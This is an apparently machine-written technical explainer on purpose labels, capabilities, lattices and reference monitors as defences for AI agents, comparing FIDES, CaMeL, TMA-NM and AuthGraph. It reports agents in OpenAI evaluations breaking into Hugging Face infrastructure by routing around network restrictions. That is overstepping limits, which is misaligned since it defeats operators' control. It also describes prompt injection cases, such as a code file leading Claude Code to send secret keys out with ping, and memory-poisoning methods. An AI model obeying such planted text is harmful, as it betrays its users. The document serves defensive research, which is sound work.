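# Purpose-binding for AI agents: purpose labels, lattices and capabilities that limit the use of retrieved data

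## Agents, retrieved data, capabilities and lattices

Purpose-binding controls what an AI agent does with the data it retrieves. Whoever writes or collects a piece of data attaches a purpose to it, called the authored purpose. Each action the agent proposes also carries a claimed purpose, called the action purpose. A check outside the AI model lets the action run only if the two purposes are compatible. A purpose here is a declared, machine-readable use, such as `finance/pay`, rather than a person's actual reason for doing something, which no mechanism can observe.

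Many defences for agents depend on where data came from, and purpose-binding also depends on what the data was for. It uses two older ideas from computer security: capabilities, which are tokens that carry permission, and lattices, a kind of ordered set that researchers have used since the 1970s to decide where information may flow.

### How an agent acts on what it reads

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an AI model, typically a large language or vision model, that repeatedly calls tools on a person's behalf. A tool is any function that lets the model use other software, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model outputs a request to search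 the mailbox. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the context, the text the model takes as input for its next output. The model then outputs requests for the full text of some emails, which is also added to the context, and finally a request to write the summary to local storage.

When an agent reads a stranger's email, the text enters the same context as the user's request, and the model processes both as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, contrasts this with ordinary computers, where the hardware can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, which a language model cannot do. In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits this gap by planting an instruction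 in data that the agent will read, and the model follows it. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, a programming agent, to read secret keys from a configuration file. The agent then sent them to the attacker's server with `ping`, a network command that it could run without human approval.

Developers have trained models to respect markers around untrusted text, and have built detectors for instructions buried in data. Persistent attackers have got past both, and the position paper conjectures that they always will. Models do differ a great deal, however. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a step that the user's task required. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, fifteen flagship models did so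 in 19%, and one of the flagships never did. The test ran in a sandbox, and the single-author preprint gives no confidence interval for the comparison. Even the model that never attempted the action can't be guaranteed to resist, because an attacker can change the wording until something works.

The model also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The page shows that the issue depends on another one, so the agent summarises both, which helps the user. They distinguish this from an injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, both of which are hard to judge from the wording alone.

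### A payment to a test account

Data can also mislead an agent when there is no attacker. Suppose a company's finance department keeps a register of bank accounts. A trusted employee wrote one entry to test the payment system, so its authored purpose is `finance/test`. Later a user asks the agent to pay a supplier, an action whose purpose is `finance/pay`. The agent retrieves the test account from the register (perhaps because the employee had copied the supplier's name into it) and proposes a transfer to that account. The transfer goes through, so the supplier isn't paid.

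The entry contains no hidden instruction. The employee was entitled to write it, the user to request the payment, and the register is the right place to look for an account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that security requirements apply to a prohibited action whether it results from manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. But somebody first has to state the prohibition in a form that software can check, and this company has no recorded rule against paying money into an account listed in the register.

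### Deputies, capabilities and monitors

The mistake resembles an old one called the confused deputy, in which a program acting on someone's behalf misapplies a permission that it holds for another job. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the name with a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler had permission to overwrite the file, though the user did not, and the billing information was lost.

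According to Hardy, the compiler had two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The engineers added a system call to switch between them. Some applications soon needed more than two, and when Hardy last counted, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as an "unforgeable ticket" proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. The term does not refer here to a model's abilities. Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced it in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. With capabilities, the compiler holds one ticket for the statistics file, the user hands over another for the debugging output, and the compiler uses the matching ticket for each kind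 of output. A user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot get the compiler to write debugging output there just by giving the file's name.

A holder can also weaken a capability before passing it on. This is attenuation, the derivation of a narrower capability from a broader one, and it never works in reverse. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it into a credential for cloud services. Their example is a storage service whose data comes in numbered chunks. The service holds a secret key K and computes a chain of keyed digests (HMACs), short codes that nobody can produce without the key:

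- s₀ = HMAC(K, random number), which grants full access
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}"), which grants access to those chunks only
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation == read"), which grants reading of those chunks only

Anyone who holds s₁ can compute s₂ without contacting the service. Someone who receives only s₂ cannot compute s₁ from it, so they cannot remove the read-only condition. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks that every condition holds.

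Neither device would have stopped the payment to the test account. The agent may hold a valid capability, attenuated to transfers below some limit from one company account, and the transfer satisfies it. The agent reads the destination from the register, and the capability carries no information about what that data was for. Birgisson and colleagues list purpose among the things a condition on a credential can restrict, but such a condition limits the permission without attaching a purpose label to the register entry.

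A component other than the model should do the checking. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to always run, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to meet the size requirement.

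The requirement that the monitor always runs is still hard to meet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the agents used a shared service for fetching software packages that could still send requests to the outside on their behalf.

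For an agent, the monitor sits between the model's proposed call and the tool, as in Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate. In his demonstration, a fixed output stands in for a compromised model and proposes redirecting a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, runs the call because the tool exists and the account number has the right format. ScopeGate refuses the same call because the account is not on a list that the operator fixed beforehand. None of 48 prepared attempts to get around the final version succeeded, though an earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the check against the maximum amount failed to catch. Bugs like this are why Anderson insisted on a mechanism small enough to test.

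ScopeGate is the published work closest to the finance example, but it leaves a gap. If the operator had drawn up the list of approved accounts from the finance register, the test account would be on it.

Labels on the data itself are the other established tool. Information-flow control means labelling data, carrying the labels over to whatever a system derives from it, and checking them before an action. Two kinds of label are standard:

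- A confidentiality label marks who may learn a piece of data. The monitor blocks any action that would carry the data to somebody else.
- An integrity label marks how far a system may rely on a piece of data when it chooses an action. Text from an unknown website gets a low one, and the monitor can then refuse to let that text set the recipient of a transfer.

Systems vary in how they assign and enforce such labels by source, but neither kind of label blocks the test account, because the agent is paying on behalf of someone who may see the register and a trusted colleague wrote the entry. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguishes between a trusted directory, which may supply evidence about who an approved recipient is, and a retrieved document, which has no authority to add a recipient even if it contains a request to copy someone in. The finance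 register is a trusted directory in this sense, so it may supply account numbers, and the one it supplied is genuine but unsuitable.

### Ordering purposes

A monitor needs a computable definition of "fits" to compare the purpose of the payment with the purpose of the entry, and an ordering of purposes provides one. For example, four purposes can be arranged in a diamond. `finance` is at the top and permits both paying and testing. `finance/test` and `finance/pay` are at the left and right corners and permit one use each. `none` is at the bottom and permits nothing.

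Write P ≤ Q when Q permits everything that P permits. This is the permissiveness order, in which a purpose is lower when it permits less. It is a partial order, which means that three things hold:

- Every purpose is ≤ itself.
- If P ≤ Q and Q ≤ R, then P ≤ R.
- If P ≤ Q and Q ≤ P, then P and Q are the same purpose.

The order is partial because some pairs have no ranking. For example, `finance/test` and `finance/pay` are unranked because each permits something the other does not.

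The join of two purposes is their least upper bound, the lowest purpose at or above both. The meet is their greatest lower bound, the highest purpose at or below both. The join of `finance/test` and `finance/pay` is `finance`, and their meet is `none`. If one purpose is below the other, the higher one is the join and the lower one is the meet, so `finance/test` and `finance` have the join `finance` and the meet `finance/test`. An ordered set in which every pair has a join and a meet is a lattice.

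The use of lattices in security goes back to Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which argued that the lattice structure follows from what it means for information to flow. Suppose that a system permits copying a value from file a to file b, and from b to c, but forbids copying from a to c. The two permitted copies still move the value from a to c, so a consistent system must also permit the direct copy, which is the second property in the list above. In practice, a lattice reduces the number of comparisons a system has to make. Several sources may each flow into a destination exactly when their join may, so the system can check the join once instead of checking every source.

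Denning's paper and most texts on information flow order labels the opposite way from the permissiveness order used here. Denning's order follows the direction in which information may move, from unclassified up through confidential and secret to top secret, so higher means more restricted. In one of Denning's examples, medical information may enter only files marked medical, and a mixture of medical and financial information may enter only files that carry both marks. Because the mixture may enter fewer files than either ingredient, it is higher than both in Denning's order and lower than both in the permissiveness order. Denning's join therefore corresponds to the meet here, which matters when working out what purpose a combined result inherits.

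### The purpose-binding rule

The rule fits on one line:

> An action may run only if its purpose fits the authored purpose of every input and the purpose of the permission it uses.

"Fits" means "is at or below" in the permissiveness order. If a is the action purpose, p₁ to pₙ are the authored purposes of the inputs, and c is the purpose of the permission, the monitor checks that a ≤ pᵢ for every i and that a ≤ c.

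In the example, a is `finance/pay`. The agent's permission is for payments, so c is also `finance/pay`, and a ≤ c holds. The retrieved entry has the authored purpose `finance/test`, and `finance/pay` ≤ `finance/test` is false. The monitor blocks the transfer, and the agent has to find another entry. An entry with the purpose `finance/pay`, or the broader `finance`, would pass. The rule also blocks the opposite mistake, where a test run retrieves a supplier's real account and sends money to it. It would not catch a `finance/pay` entry that belongs to the wrong supplier, because the entry's purpose still fits the payment.

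When the agent pays into the test account, it acts on data meant for another use, and the harm would be the same if nobody outside the company ever saw the entry. The rule also covers disclosing data for another use. Suppose a colleague in marketing asks the agent to send an outside agency a list of suppliers, and the agent includes the suppliers' account numbers. The numbers are correct and no payment goes to the wrong account, but the company recorded them for paying suppliers, and the action's purpose is `marketing`. Since `marketing` ≤ `finance/pay` is false, the monitor stops the message. Permission to read the register does not let the agent send the numbers. As Zhou and Zhang point out, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. They also note that revoking access cannot recall information that has already reached a recipient, so the monitor has to check the message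 before it leaves.

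## Checks on where data came from, and the misuse they allow

A source-authority check allows or denies an action based on where its inputs came from. Developers built these checks to prevent prompt injection, and they stop nearly all of it in published benchmarks. They would still let the agent pay into the test account, because the account number comes from a register the company trusts.

### How FIDES labels data and checks actions

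FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, applies information-flow control to tool calls. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) assume that an outsider can tamper with some of the data that tools fetch, such as web pages and incoming emails. They also assume that the user's messages, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

Tools label data as they return it. A search of the public web returns untrusted data that anyone may read, while a search of a company database returns trusted data that only some people may read. A tool can put one label on a whole result or a separate label on each field. With separate labels, an email's sender address, which mail servers can authenticate, may count as trusted even though the body does not.

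Each label has two parts:

- The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted. Data derived from both kinds is U.
- The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

Costa and colleagues order labels in Denning's direction, with T below U, so they combine two labels by taking the join.

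The planner is the part of the agent that passes messages between the model and the tools, and it keeps a label for the context as a whole. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, to go to the user's manager. With a basic planner, the label changes as follows:

1. The context holds only the user's request, so its label is trusted and public.
2. The agent reads the mailbox. One of the emails comes from a stranger and carries the label U. The planner joins this label to the context's own, and the context becomes U.
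3. The model outputs a request to send the summary. No reliable method exists for telling which messages in the context influenced that output, so the request takes the label of the whole context, U.
4. Before the call runs, a monitor compares its label with the policy for that tool.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first lets a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, run only if the request and its arguments are labelled T. The second lets a tool send data out only if every recipient belongs to the data's reader set. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, allows calls to these outbound tools if they satisfy either policy. On this view, a request that arose in a trusted context reflects what the user wanted, even if it sends private data to someone outside the reader set.

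In the email example the context is U. Unless the manager already had the right to read all the emails, the monitor blocks the summary, even though the user asked for it and there was no attack. A basic planner runs into this constantly, because one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does afterwards.

### Isolating untrusted text

FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the model's context. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the context's, the planner stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. If the user wants the last three emails forwarded to a colleague on Slack, the model can request a message whose body is `#read_emails_0`, and the planner swaps in the real text when the call runs. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so both are T, and a policy can allow the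 message even though its body is untrusted.

Some model has to read the text to summarize it. FIDES passes the variable to an isolated model that has no tools, and stores that model's answer in another variable. An instruction hidden in an email can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it cannot cause a tool call.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the text contains, as when the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the mailbox. The planner can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no and then read only that answer. FIDES records the answer's type in the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes or no lowest, then a choice from a fixed list, then free text. A policy may accept an untrusted yes or no in a consequential action, since one bit gives an attacker little control. The planner can also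 read a variable in full, but its context then becomes untrusted.

The guarantee covers direct flows of data. Somebody who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stronger guarantee would rule out most useful tasks.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which isolates untrusted text in a similar way but fixes more in advance. CaMeL uses a context free of retrieved data to plan how data will move between tools, and it restricts the tool calls with capabilities. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the agent is working, whereas FIDES lets the planner inspect a result and accept the restrictions that follow. If an email contains a to-do list, FIDES can read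 the list and then ask for approval of each consequential step, but CaMeL would need the steps beforehand.

### Benchmark results and what later tests added

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. They counted 152 successful attacks with GPT-4o and no defence, and none with FIDES and its policies switched on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded three successes with FIDES on, which they reclassified after inspecting them.

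The zero depends on correct labels, which were easy to get right in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks to work from.

The defence also cost the agent a good deal of its usefulness. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

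| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking failures were intentional, because tasks in that environment often tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which an integrity policy forbids when the file is untrusted. In the travel environment, GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

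Both models date from 2024, and several groups have published further measurements since. Kolluri and colleagues (February 2026) object to the way earlier papers reported the loss in performance from defending an agent. They say those papers counted only the tasks that a defended agent finished without human approval, and compared it with an undefended agent that no sensible company would run without human approval. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by showing the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

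Part of the saving comes from endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. The email's label changes from U to T, and any later call may then rely on it. The user cannot endorse the email for only one kind of action.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) ran CaMeL in May 2026 as a comparison for their own defence, in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*. No attack succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 53% of the tasks and took about 49 seconds per task, compared with 79% and five seconds for the undefended agent. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed none, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its strict plan caused this. They have a competing defence, so an independent run would be useful. They also say that FIDES completes about 25% of tasks, but they report no run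 of FIDES in their results tables, and the figures from Costa and colleagues average about 50%.

### Fixing authority when a memory is written

FIDES tracks labels while an agent works on a task, but many agents also save notes and reuse them weeks later, when the record of a note's origin may be lost. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The agent may rewrite an attacker's text in its own words, so that the note looks like the agent's own. A trusted tool may repeat the text, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

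Louck's defence, TMA-NM, has a monitor attach an origin to each item at the moment of writing. The origin determines what the item may do later:

| Origin | What the item may do |
|---|---|
| User | Cause an action |
| Trusted tool | Cause an action |
| Agent | Inform an answer |
| Untrusted external source | Neither |

The monitor determines an item's origin from the channel it arrived through and ignores any claims about origin in the text. All of Louck's guarantees depend on authenticated channels, such as tools that sign their responses.

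Anything derived from an untrusted item is also untrusted, so a summary of a malicious page gains no authority even if it looks harmless. The monitor can apply this rule without inspecting a tool's internal workings, by checking the arguments and memory items that went into the call. A tool's output counts as trusted only if all of these inputs were trusted and the tool is on an approved list.

The agent also has to be able to use legitimate outside information, such as a new supplier's account number that arrives by email. It may act on such a value if two independent trusted sources confirm it or, failing that, if the user approves the action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common supplier of data. A company's internal registry and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same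 vendor would not. The user's approval works once and only for a specific tool, value and amount, so nobody can obtain approval for one payee and then substitute another.

When the agent proposes a consequential action, TMA-NM runs this algorithm:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the payee of a transfer.
2. Collect the untrusted items in memory that led the agent to that value.
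3. If there are none, allow the action.
4. If there are some, count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
5. If there are fewer, look for a fresh user approval of this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
6. Otherwise, deny the action.

Louck tested the design on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did an average of 68% of attacks that first disguised the data's origin in one of the three ways. With TMA-NM, no attack succeeded in 192 runs of the direct attack or in 192 runs of each type of disguise. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 2% in each case. TMA-NM also authorised every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed.

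The comparison with rival defences deserves less weight because Louck did not run CaMeL or FIDES for it. The "CaMeL/Fides-style" entry is a short rule Louck wrote, which assumes that nobody has tampered with the memory and therefore authorises every action based on it. As a result, attacks succeed 84% and 68% of the time, the same as with no defence. The other rivals in the main comparison are also simplified rules.

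In other experiments, when Louck removed the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. When he removed the route through two trusted sources, attacks still failed, but task completion dropped from 96% to 77% because the monitor blocked legitimate outside information. An attacker who had taken over one trusted source failed, but one who had taken over two independent sources succeeded in 67% of runs until Louck required three sources.

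Step 2 of the algorithm may be hard to carry out because the monitor must know which stored item led the agent to a value, and a language model's output does not reliably show this. Louck acknowledges that an agent could assemble an account number from several fragments in its context without the monitor detecting it.

### The test account passes

In the finance example, a trusted employee wrote the register entry, and the agent reads it through an authenticated company tool. TMA-NM therefore gives it the origin "trusted tool". When the agent proposes the transfer, the algorithm runs as follows:

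1. The value is the number of the test account.
2. No untrusted item led the agent to it.
3. The algorithm allows the transfer.

The algorithm never reaches the step that asks for two confirmations. Louck intended this, and writes that values from a trusted tool need no prompt to the user. FIDES also allows the transfer. The user's request and the register entry are both labelled T, so the context stays T and the transfer satisfies the policy for consequential calls.

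The supplier's real account has the same origin and label as the test account, so these checks have to treat the two alike. If the company marks the whole register as untrusted, the monitor also holds up payments to the real account. Costa and colleagues mention a finer integrity label, which lists everyone who could have written the data, but it can't distinguish the two accounts if the same employee writes both test and real entries.

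The company could require two confirmations for every payment, wherever the account number came from. That would often work here, because an invoice or the supplier's own records would show a different number. But it would also send many ordinary payments to a person for approval, since a second independent source is not always available. Louck leaves open how often one exists.

Reader sets do somewhat better on the earlier disclosure example, in which the agent sends suppliers' account numbers to an outside agency. The agency is not in the reader set for those numbers, so a company that enforces the confidentiality policy on every message would block this one. The looser arrangement of Kolluri and colleagues allows the message because the request came from a trusted user in a trusted context. Even the strict version fails if the agency is a permitted reader for another reason, such as handling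 some of the company's payments.

### A good source with a bad value

AuthGraph, a defence built by Wang and colleagues, checks sources more precisely. A planning model lists the tools the task should need and, for each sensitive argument, which tool may supply the value. This model works from the user's request and the list of available tools, and normally sees no retrieved data. If the user wants to book a flight, for example, the flight number has to come from the flight search. A second component records what the agent does, and a checker compares this record with the plan. If an instruction hidden in a hotel listing gets the agent to use a fraudulent flight number, the checker doesn't find that number in the flight search results and blocks the booking.

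On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced successful attacks from 40% to 1%, and the share of tasks completed fell only from 79% to 76%. Without the check on where argument values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker corrupts the flight search's own database, AuthGraph accepts the fraudulent number because it does come from the flight search. They left such attacks out of their tests. The same limitation applies to the finance example. AuthGraph's planning model would presumably require the account number to come from the finance register. The test account's number is in that register, so a simple text search finds it and the check passes. If the text search had failed, a language model would have checked the number instead, but with instructions to look for signs of prompt injection and explicitly not to judge whether the number serves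 the user's goal.

An attacker who controls the corrupted database may be able to alter a purpose label along with the account number, so purpose-binding would not necessarily catch the fraudulent flight. The test entry, by contrast, has an honest author, who would have labelled it correctly.

Wang and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the user tells the agent to act on whatever a file contains, such as inviting the person listed there to a project. If somebody has altered the file, the agent invites the wrong person. They point out that a check which looks only at tools and types of source cannot distinguish this from the honest case, because the tool and the source of the value are the expected ones. In their view, the user has chosen to trust the file, and a defence that blocked the action would overrule that choice. The finance user did not choose to trust the test account. They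 asked for a supplier to be paid and probably never saw the register.

In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when a genuine result reaches the wrong place. In their example, one task checks the status of order 1837, and another is supposed to cancel order 2941. A fault in the surrounding software delivers the unaltered result for order 1837 to the second task, and the agent cancels order 1837.

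One benchmark covers 19 kinds of application, from email to smart homes, in which queues, caches and recovery systems deliver old results to the wrong task. An independent program checks whether the agent left the simulated environment in the wrong state. The main experiment covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven of the applications, usually with ten trials for each combination. On average, 65% of trials ended in the wrong state, and in 64 of the 168 combinations every trial did.

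The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation and the framework for less than 1%. Claude Opus 5 ended in the wrong state in 2% of trials and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 97%. The 99% average that the paper reports across the full benchmark comes only from GPT-5.5 with one framework, LlamaIndex.

Some models that resist prompt injection still act wrongly on a genuine result that is misplaced. Zhi and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same misplaced result in two versions, one unchanged and one with an added instruction to act on the wrong object. The model refused the instruction every time but acted wrongly on the unchanged result every time. Training a model to distrust suspicious text does not prepare it for genuine text in the wrong place.

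A capable model might notice that a register entry is for testing, especially if the entry is marked as a test. The results for Claude Opus 5 make this plausible when the mismatch is visible, but other experiments in the study suggest that such hints are unreliable. GPT-5.5 relied on an old approval to share files in every trial. It still shared the file in 20% of trials when the researchers told it that the approval no longer held, and in 60% when the result itself included fields showing that it was badly out of date. A purpose written next to an account number would probably help the model in the same partial way, which is a reason to have a monitor compare the purposes.

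Zhi and colleagues tried three such checks outside the model:

- One matches each result to the call that requested it.
- One gives each result a ticket that can authorise a single change.
- One rejects an action if its object has changed since the result was produced.

With GPT-5.5 in two applications, each check removed all the errors and blocked no legitimate action. None of the three checks uses a purpose label, so a company that worries mainly about misplaced results doesn't need purpose-binding. However, all three would allow the payment to the test account. The entry was unsuitable from the day the employee wrote it, but the agent itself requested it for the current task, had not used it before, and received the register's current contents.

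The study supports the criticism of source checks only indirectly, because the defences it tests are runtime checks of this kind rather than systems such as FIDES or TMA-NM. It does show that agents often act on accurate data where it does not apply. A label that records only the source would stay the same when the data moves between tasks.

### In defence of source checks

FIDES and TMA-NM are designed to stop outsiders from controlling an agent. The payment to the test account involves no outsider, so it would be unfair to count the finance example as a failure of either system to do its job. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models also make mistakes on trusted data, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. A company that had to choose one kind of check would have good reason to choose the source check, since an undefended agent followed most of the direct attacks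 in Louck's test.

Purpose-binding also depends on checking where data and its labels came from. Suppose a stranger emails the company a fake invoice and labels its account number `finance/pay`. The action purpose is also `finance/pay`, so a monitor that compares only purposes would approve the transfer. To prevent this, the monitor must also check who wrote the label and whether that person may assign purposes to the data.

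One of Louck's experiments tests something close to this. The attacker knew how TMA-NM worked and added statements to the untrusted text saying that the finance department or the bank had verified it. A language model that screened the text for malicious content let about 13% of these attacks through. TMA-NM stopped all of them because it determines the text's origin from the channel and ignores any claims in the text. A purpose monitor would likewise have to get its labels through an authenticated channel that the attacker cannot write to.

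A statement can be false even if its author is authenticated and its label is correct. For example, a lawful publisher may make a false claim about a competitor. Neither the author check nor the label check covers whom the statement is about.

Source checks can also enforce purposes if the data for each purpose is kept in a separate source. The company could keep its test accounts in one register and its live accounts in another. AuthGraph's planning model could then specify the live register as the only permitted source of account numbers, and the checker would block the test account. This takes little effort and would solve the problem in the finance example. The register's name in effect serves as a purpose label, which works as long as there are few purposes and the data stays in its register. Once the agent saves an account number in its memory, TMA-NM records only that it came from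 a trusted tool, not which register it came from. Data that serves several purposes would also have to be copied into several registers.

FIDES could carry explicit purposes with little change. Costa and colleagues require only that labels form a lattice, and they already extend theirs with a part that ranks types of answer, so a purpose could be another part. The planner would combine purposes as it combines the other parts, and labels would likewise tend to become too restrictive as more data enters the context. The register entry would still need an initial purpose, and the integrity and confidentiality labels that FIDES's tools attach do not contain one.

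## Purpose labels on stored data: from databases to agents

About twenty years ago, researchers worked out how to attach purposes to stored data. Companies were promising customers that they would use personal details only for certain purposes. Websites could publish these promises in a machine-readable format called P3P, but P3P had no effect on what happened inside a company's database. Ordinary access control couldn't enforce the promises either, because it determines which user may perform which action on which data, and a promise to use an address only for billing doesn't specify any users. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) and the later *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li) proposed that the database check each query against a purpose stored with the data.

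### The compliance condition

Byun and Li arrange purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. Their example is a company that sells to consumers:

```
General-Purpose
  Admin
    Profiling
    Analysis
  Purchase
  Shipping
  Marketing
    Direct
      D-Email
        Special-Offers
        Service-Updates
      D-Phone
    Third-Party
      T-Email
      T-Postal
```

Each piece of data carries an intended purpose, and each query states an access purpose. These are the authored purpose and the action purpose under other names, with a query as the action. An intended purpose consists of two sets, the allowed purposes (AIP) and the prohibited purposes (PIP). Together they permit the following set:

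> IP* = AIP↓ − PIP↕

AIP↓ contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. PIP↕ contains the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. A query complies if and only if its access purpose is in IP*.

Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits the more general purposes above it, because they include the prohibited one. Suppose a customer's record allows `General-Purpose` and prohibits `Third-Party`. A query for `Admin` complies, but a query for `Marketing` does not, because marketing includes marketing by third parties. An employee who wants to phone the customer on the company's own behalf has to state `Direct` or `D-Phone` as the purpose.

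In another example from Byun and Li, the data's label allows `Admin` and `Direct` but prohibits `D-Email`. They list the permitted purposes as `Admin`, `Profiling` and `Analysis`. By their own definition, the list should also include `D-Phone`, which is below `Direct` and neither above nor below `D-Email`. The omission looks like a mistake, and it shows how easily a person can misjudge what a label permits.

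When a label has no prohibited purposes, the condition reduces to a ≤ p in the permissiveness order for at least one allowed purpose p. However, the tree is not a lattice, because it has no `none` at the bottom and so two purposes on separate branches have no meet.

### The test account in a database

To make the check fast, Byun and Li give each purpose its own bit and store a label as two strings of bits. The finance example needs three bits: `finance` is 100, `finance/test` is 010 and `finance/pay` is 001. The test entry allows only `finance/test`, so its allowed string is 010 and its prohibited string is 000. The agent's query has the access purpose `finance/pay`, or 001. The published procedure then runs as follows:

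1. Combine the access purpose with the prohibited string: 001 AND 000 = 000. The label does not prohibit the purpose, so the check continues.
2. Combine the access purpose with the allowed string: 001 AND 010 = 000. They have no bit in common, so the label does not allow the purpose either.
3. Return "false".

An entry labelled `finance` has the allowed string 111, because `finance` covers both purposes below it, and it would pass.

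The database applies this check by rewriting the query. Byun and Li add a clause to SQL, the standard query language, in which the user states the access purpose. The agent's query might read:

```
SELECT account FROM register
WHERE supplier = 'Acme' FOR finance/pay
```

The database turns the last clause into a condition on every row:

```
SELECT account FROM register
WHERE supplier = 'Acme'
AND Comp_Check('001', row_aip, row_pip)
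```

The test entry fails the condition, so the results exclude it. If the register also holds Acme's real account, the agent receives that one. Otherwise, it receives nothing and can tell the user that no account is on file. The check therefore prevents the payment when the agent reads the register, one step before the purpose-binding rule would stop the proposed transfer.

This works only if the test entry has a label of its own. Byun and Li allow labels at four levels:

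| Label on | Their example | If the purpose doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Table | A web server's access log | The database rejects the query |
| Column | Card details in a table of orders | The database rejects the query |
| Row | A customer's postal address | The database leaves out the row |
| Cell | One customer's income | The database leaves out the row |

The finance example needs labels on rows or cells, because a single label on the whole register would not separate the test account from the real ones.

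The database also checks the columns that a query uses only to select rows. Suppose a company may give customers' names to third parties but not their incomes. A query for the names of customers who earn more than 100,000 would return only names, but it would reveal that each of those customers earns more than that amount. The query fails because the database also checks the income column.

Two defaults matter for a company that labels its data gradually. A query that states no purpose gets the root of the tree, so it can read only data that allows every use. A table without labels gets no check, so forgetting to label a table opens it to every purpose.

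Byun and Li measured the overhead of purpose labels on an Oracle database with a table of 100,000 rows and seven columns. With labels on rows, the overhead stayed the same however many columns a query read, while labels on cells added a check for every column. Going from five purposes to fourteen made no substantial difference, but the storage the labels took up mattered more. By their formula, cell labels for fourteen purposes add about 25 bytes to a seven-column row. In a table with very short rows, they doubled the table's size and slowed queries considerably. The relative slowdown also grew as rows were added, up to a million, but an index that stored the result of each check in advance removed most of it.

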